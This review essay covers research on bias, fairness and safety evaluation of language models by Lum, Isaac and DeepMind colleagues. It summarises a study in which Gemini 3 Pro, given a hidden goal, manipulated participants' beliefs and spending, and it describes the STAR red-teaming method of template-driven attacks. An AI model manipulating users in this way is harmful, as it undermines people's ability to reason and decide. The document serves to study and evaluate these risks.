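Later work on dialect bias also found that the set-up of a test matters. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and the other in Standard American English. The researchers asked three models to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models saw each tweet alone in one format and both versions together in the other.

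The models rated the African-American versions more negatively in both formats, but the gap was larger when they rated the pair together. A test that shows one text at a time could therefore understate the bias when an employer uses a model to rank applicants, since ranking involves comparison. However, the increase was consistent across all the Llama models the researchers tried only when the prompt named the dialects.

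Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets alone, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to side-by-side ratings, so testing only tweets rated alone would have overstated how well the training worked.

Kondapally and colleagues extend the RUTEd study's concern to race-related bias and to somewhat newer models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Unlike that study, theirs didn't test whether the two formats rank models in the same order, and rating the content of a tweet for laziness is itself fairly different from ordinary use.

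### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

If bias has to be measured separately for each use, it is unclear what it would mean to call a model fair in general. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that a general-purpose language model cannot meet the formal definitions of fairness that researchers developed for narrower systems.

The simplest definition is fairness through unawareness, which requires leaving sensitive attributes such as gender out of a model's input. For example, a bank can delete the gender column from a table of loan applicants. When couples complained that Goldman Sachs's Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, the bank appealed to this idea, saying that it did not base decisions on gender.

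Language models learn from ordinary text, so developers can't remove gender by deleting a column, as they could in a table of data. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" removes the reason the trip was easy. Even without explicit labels, models can infer a writer's age, location and gender from the writing. Outsiders also could not verify that a developer had removed such information, because developers of leading models disclose too little about their training data.

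Another family of definitions, group fairness, compares a model's results across groups. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions for each group. Equalised odds requires each group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. These definitions can only be applied to a particular population, because the same rule can be fair in one place and unfair in another. For example, if an employer's software shortlists everyone with a degree, it satisfies demographic parity in a city where 40 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women have degrees, but not in a city where 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women do.

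Courts and banks can check a system for bias against the people they serve, but a general-purpose model has no single population of users and no fixed task. The same attribute also needs to be treated differently in different tasks. A lender may need to ignore gender, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, and someone asking for help with an email about sexism at work needs the model to understand gender. Removing every attribute that could be sensitive in some context would leave the model with little useful information.

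Two models that are each fair may produce unfair results when combined. Lum made a similar point earlier about Twitter's many algorithms.

"Impossibility" is a strong word for what the paper establishes. Anthis and colleagues say they did not develop their claims mathematically, though they rely partly on other researchers' theorem that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population to which someone might apply it. But that theorem applies to narrow models too, and people still make useful judgements about whether a lending model is fair to a bank's customers. Anthis and colleagues also claim that the problem is intractable for language models because the number of combinations of users, tasks and attributes is enormous. This is a persuasive argument about how much work fairness would take, but it does not prove that fairness is impossible. It also does not rule out a model that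 comes reasonably close to fairness in the uses that matter most, and Anthis and colleagues leave open how far developers could partly satisfy the definitions of fairness.

The argument is strongest against certifying a language model as fair in general. A hospital that uses one only to sort referral letters has a specific task and set of patients, so it can measure group fairness much as it would for any other software.

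This is close to what Anthis and colleagues recommend. They want evaluations designed for particular contexts with the affected people involved, and developers to share data on how people use their models and how the models respond to real prompts. Since nobody could test every use by hand, they also suggest using AI to simulate users and judge responses. They acknowledge the risk that an AI judge will have its own biases, and the RUTEd results give a reason to take that risk seriously. A simulated conversation is also a stand-in for real use, so someone would have to show that its results hold in real use.

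### Measuring manipulation at Google DeepMind

Lum works on a multidisciplinary team at Google DeepMind, according to the Council on Criminal Justice. Her work there includes a large study with human participants, a step that the RUTEd paper had left for later. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which has twelve authors including Lum, tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. The paper describes the methods behind results that Google had published with the model.

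The researchers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, such as by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Persuading someone with sound evidence doesn't count. They distinguish how often the model uses manipulative tactics (its *propensity*) from how much people's beliefs or behaviour change (its *efficacy*).

They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards that also favoured one side. In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone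 or make things up. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again and decided whether to act on it, including by committing money.

The model could behave manipulatively when prompted to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour in the experiments. The results differed between topics and countries, so results from a test on American voters may not apply to financial advice in India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

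That last finding resembles the RUTEd result, because counting suspicious phrases in a transcript is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people, and developers would like the count to be enough. But Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it disrespects a person's ability to decide. On that view, counting the phrases is worthwhile in itself, even though the count shouldn't be used to predict their effect.

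The efficacy measure counts any change of belief or behaviour after the conversation, so it cannot distinguish manipulation from persuasion with good arguments. This could explain some of the mismatch between tactics and success. The experiments also stop well short of serious harm, since deliberately causing it would be unethical. Participants recruited through crowd-working websites may also respond differently from people who ask a chatbot about their own savings or health.

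## What has Isaac argued and built at DeepMind?

Isaac was at DeepMind by 2019, several years before Lum joined Google DeepMind. The Oakland study had shown that a disparity in police records can come from where officers patrol. Isaac and his DeepMind colleague Silvia Chiappa worked on the more general problem of how to tell whether a difference between groups in a data set is unfair.

### When is a disparity unfair?

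In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019), Chiappa and Isaac argue that whether a difference between groups is unfair depends on how it arose. They draw the process behind a data set as a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. In their main example, college admissions, one arrow runs directly from an applicant's gender to the college's decision. A second path runs from gender through choice of department to the decision, because women apply more often to certain departments.

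To see why the path matters, suppose 100 men and 100 women with equal qualifications apply to a college with two departments. One admits 60 per cent of its applicants and the other 20 per cent, and neither favours men or women. If 80 of the men but only 20 of the women choose the first department, the college admits 52 men and 28 women.

The whole gap here comes from the choice of department, not from the college marking women down, which would certainly be unfair. Chiappa and Isaac say the gap could be considered fair as far as the college's own responsibility goes. It could still be unfair if society had discouraged women from applying to the first department, and it would be unfair if the college had cut admission rates in the departments women prefer. The admissions figures could be the same in all three cases, so the data alone may not show whether the gap is fair.

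The diagram also lets an analyst measure each path separately. The direct effect of gender is:

direct effect = E[Yₘ(D_w)] − E[Y_w]

Y is 1 for an admission and 0 for a rejection, and E means the average. Y_w is the result for a woman. Yₘ(D_w) is the result for someone whom the college treats as a man but who chooses departments as women do. Both averages are 28 per cent in the example, so the direct effect is zero. The calculation depends on an accurate diagram, and an unmeasured common cause can make an effect impossible to work out from the data.

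Chiappa and Isaac used this approach to revisit a dispute about COMPAS, software that scored defendants' risk of reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. The developer, Equivant, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same rate of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then showed that an imperfect tool generally can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates for two groups whose recorded reoffending rates differ. In Broward County, those rates were 52 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

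Chiappa and Isaac consider that conflict irrelevant, because both standards rely on the recorded rates being accurate. As in Oakland, those rates depend partly on where police patrol. Suppose two groups reoffend equally often, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one and a quarter in the other. A model that predicted rearrest perfectly would make no errors for either group but would still rate the first as twice as risky.

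This is a good reason not to accept either standard as proof that COMPAS is fair. But Chiappa and Isaac offer their diagram only as a possible account of the data, and they don't estimate how much of the 13-point difference comes from policing. If policing explains only a small part of it, the conflict between the two standards still matters to defendants.

### Who gets a say?

Since calling a path unfair is partly an ethical judgement, it matters who makes it. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) argued that AI researchers should use post-colonial and decolonial theory to foresee harm, especially to the vulnerable peoples who still bear the worst effects of innovation. These theories study how the power relations of empire persist after it ends. The three proposed that researchers question their own assumptions as part of technical work, learn from people they would normally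 expect to teach, and renew the political and emotional ties between communities.

In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) looked at what happens when AI projects try to involve the public. They support participation but warn of "participation-washing", in which developers call something participation when it isn't, do it badly, or use participants' voices to support a decision already made. They point to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, which claimed legitimacy by working through local chiefs while the British kept power.

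Their three case studies differ in how much control participants had. In the Masakhane project, more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. They voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced 46 benchmarks. Companies could still use the results to make money without supporting the communities. In New Zealand, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. To keep companies from profiting in this way, they refused to give them the data and insisted that any technology built from it should primarily benefit Māori people.

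The third case is Google's Data Cards Playbook, group exercises for documenting data sets. Participants have fixed roles and little or no opportunity to question what the data is for. Better documentation might improve an image-recognition system, but that would not help refugees if a government used the system to target them.

A practical test for participation is whether participants can say no. By this test, the volunteer panels Isaac had proposed for predictive policing would need the power to stop or change a tool. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that participation has no agreed minimum standard and that its benefits are hard to measure, which makes it easier for a company to consult people only for appearances. They also say that company consultations can't replace democratic decisions on matters such as law enforcement.

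### Three layers of testing

Isaac later worked on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. He is the last of thirteen DeepMind authors listed on *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). The paper borrows from safety engineering the idea that a complex system can fail even when each part passes inspection, because harm can come from how people and technology interact. It therefore proposes testing at three layers, illustrated here with misinformation.

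| Layer | What to find out | Methods | Who is best placed to lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Whether the model produces false statements | Benchmarks, human ratings, adversarial testing | The model's developer |
| Human interaction | Whether people using a particular product believe them | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring | The product's developer |
| Systemic impact | Whether widespread use damages public knowledge or trust in the media | Pilot releases, impact assessments, forecasts | Governments and other outside bodies |

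Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. A model that often produces false statements may do little harm in a fiction-writing tool, while a more accurate one could mislead many people in a news service.

Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed the tests that existed in October 2023 and found that 75 per cent covered only text. Four tested audio and none tested video. Even for misrepresentation of groups and toxic content, which were better studied, 60 of the 83 tests covered only text, and 17 per cent dealt with links between occupations and two genders. Few tests went beyond the capability layer.

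In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) followed this with a more systematic search covering January 2018 to mid-December 2023. They found more than 200 evaluations and the same gaps. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10 per cent considered wider context.

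Those percentages need careful interpretation. Capability tests are easy to run, so there will always be more of them, and one good study of users may be as useful as dozens of benchmarks. The search also left out publications in languages other than English. But where there are no tests, as with video in 2023, developers clearly have no results to guide them. Some newer work has begun to fill the gaps, including the manipulation study that Lum co-wrote, which belongs to the human interaction layer.

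A test designed for a risk may not measure it. Weidinger and colleagues cite a benchmark for harmful stereotypes that paired "Norwegian" with "salmon". They also describe how developers began using WinoBias, a set of pronoun puzzles, as a general test of bias. Later tests of image generators copied its focus on gender and occupation. Lum's RUTEd study raised a similar doubt.

The systemic layer is the hardest to put into practice. Many effects on society appear only after release, and one model's influence is difficult to separate from other causes. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want developers to keep monitoring released systems and to be able to withdraw them.

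### Red teaming with Lum

Lum and Isaac wrote *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) with ten others. It is a study of red teaming, in which people try to make a system produce harmful output. Testers who choose their own attacks often return to familiar ones, and in earlier projects most testers were white. The STAR team tried to correct both problems.

A program wrote each tester's instructions by filling in a template with up to five settings:

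- the safety rule to break
- how hard to push
- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the tester chose
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed Google model. Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. When the attack targeted a demographic group, the raters normally belonged to that group. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

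The third person also normally belonged to the targeted group. The procedure therefore gives priority to the people under attack and then deals with disagreements among them, rather than arbitrating between demographic groups.

To see what difference this made, the team also collected ratings from people outside the targeted groups. The table shows how often each set of raters said the model had definitely or probably broken the rule.

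| Rule | Outside the group | Inside the group | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% | 0.37 |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant. For both rules together, the paper gives a rate of 45 per cent for insiders, but for outsiders it gives 30 per cent in the text and 39 per cent in a table. Neither figure for outsiders is consistent with their rate of 41 per cent on each rule separately. The overall gap is more likely to be about 4 points than 15. Insiders and outsiders also mostly rated different conversations, with only 17 per cent rated by both.

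Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model let a user's offensive remark pass. The study has no independent measure of harm, so it can't show which raters were more accurate. The case for matching raters to the targeted group rests mainly on the view that members of that group should have priority in judging offences against them. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve disagreements about the instructions, such as the raters' disagreement over whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule. Agreement among all raters was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

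The targeted instructions did reveal that the model was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, including some groups of non-white women, although it was not significantly more likely to do so about any one race or gender. A simpler test would have missed this.

The evidence that STAR covers a wider range of topics than other methods is weaker. The researchers sorted conversations into twenty topics, using data from STAR, two earlier red-teaming projects and chats that real users had flagged. The three most common topics account for 56 per cent of the STAR conversations, against 52 per cent for an Anthropic project and 43 per cent for one at the DEF CON hacker conference. STAR's instructions steered testers towards the intended subjects, but they didn't spread the attacks more widely. Requests for advice or recommendations made up about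 30 per cent of the conversations users had flagged, but only 1 per cent of STAR's.

### An evaluation science

By 2025 Isaac and his co-authors were asking for changes across the field. *Toward an evaluation science*, again with Isaac as last author, has ten authors from universities and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. They argue that benchmarks, red teaming and occasional audits together don't reliably show whether a system is safe to use, and they cite Lum's RUTEd paper among the calls for tests that reflect real use.

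Weidinger and colleagues take their model from older industries. Drug regulators require trials before approval and collect reports of side effects afterwards. One such database helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17. The car industry first blamed crashes on drivers, then began measuring how well cars protect their occupants, and later added the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Similarly, if monitoring showed that programmers often misunderstood working code written by AI, AI developers could start testing whether the code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

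This would cost far more than current practice. Running HELM, a large set of Stanford benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Studies that follow people for months would cost even more.

The comparison with drugs and cars has limits. A drug has an approved use and a fixed formula, while a chatbot has countless uses and its developer can change it at any time. Weidinger and colleagues recognise that AI is unusually open-ended, and suggest starting with high-risk uses such as medicine and law. Enforcement is a bigger gap in the argument. The law gave American regulators the power to make drug and car companies act on test results, but the proposals for AI are mostly about funding, shared tools and documentation.

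Deciding what to measure also still needs work. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* that evaluators often leave ideas such as "fairness" and "reasoning" too vague to test. They are studying whether AI can help turn such ideas into measurable definitions.

### Can a developer's own researchers be independent?

Much of this research comes from people whose employer makes the systems they study. The employer controls their access to its models and has an interest in what they publish. It can also end their work, as Twitter did with Lum's team.

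Some of the published work is critical of Google. Birhane and colleagues criticized a Google toolkit, and the STAR team reported that a Google model stereotyped some groups more than others. Employees can also test models that outsiders can't access. But publications are poor evidence of independence, because they wouldn't include findings the company had suppressed. Outsiders can check the arithmetic in STAR but can't repeat the experiment, because the paper doesn't name the model.

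Isaac and his co-authors made a version of this objection in 2023. They warned that developers tend to optimise for any test they run often, so the tests used to assure the public should be kept from developers. They also called for a meaningful separation between the people who build AI systems and the people who evaluate them. By that standard, DeepMind's studies are useful research but can't replace an outside assessment.

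In August 2026 the issue came up at Google itself. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reported a major restructuring of the laboratory after model delays and a series of senior departures. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described a plan to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September and into global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy.

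The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. DIGITIMES also reported internal concern that the team would be less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

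The move partly fits the 2023 advice, since the testers would no longer belong to the organisation that builds the models. But a lobbying department has its own reasons to prefer reassuring results, and testers who lose contact with developers may learn about a problem too late to fix it. To be independent, the testers would need access to the models and the freedom to publish bad news, as well as a separate place in the company. Even then, someone outside Google would need to be able to check the results.
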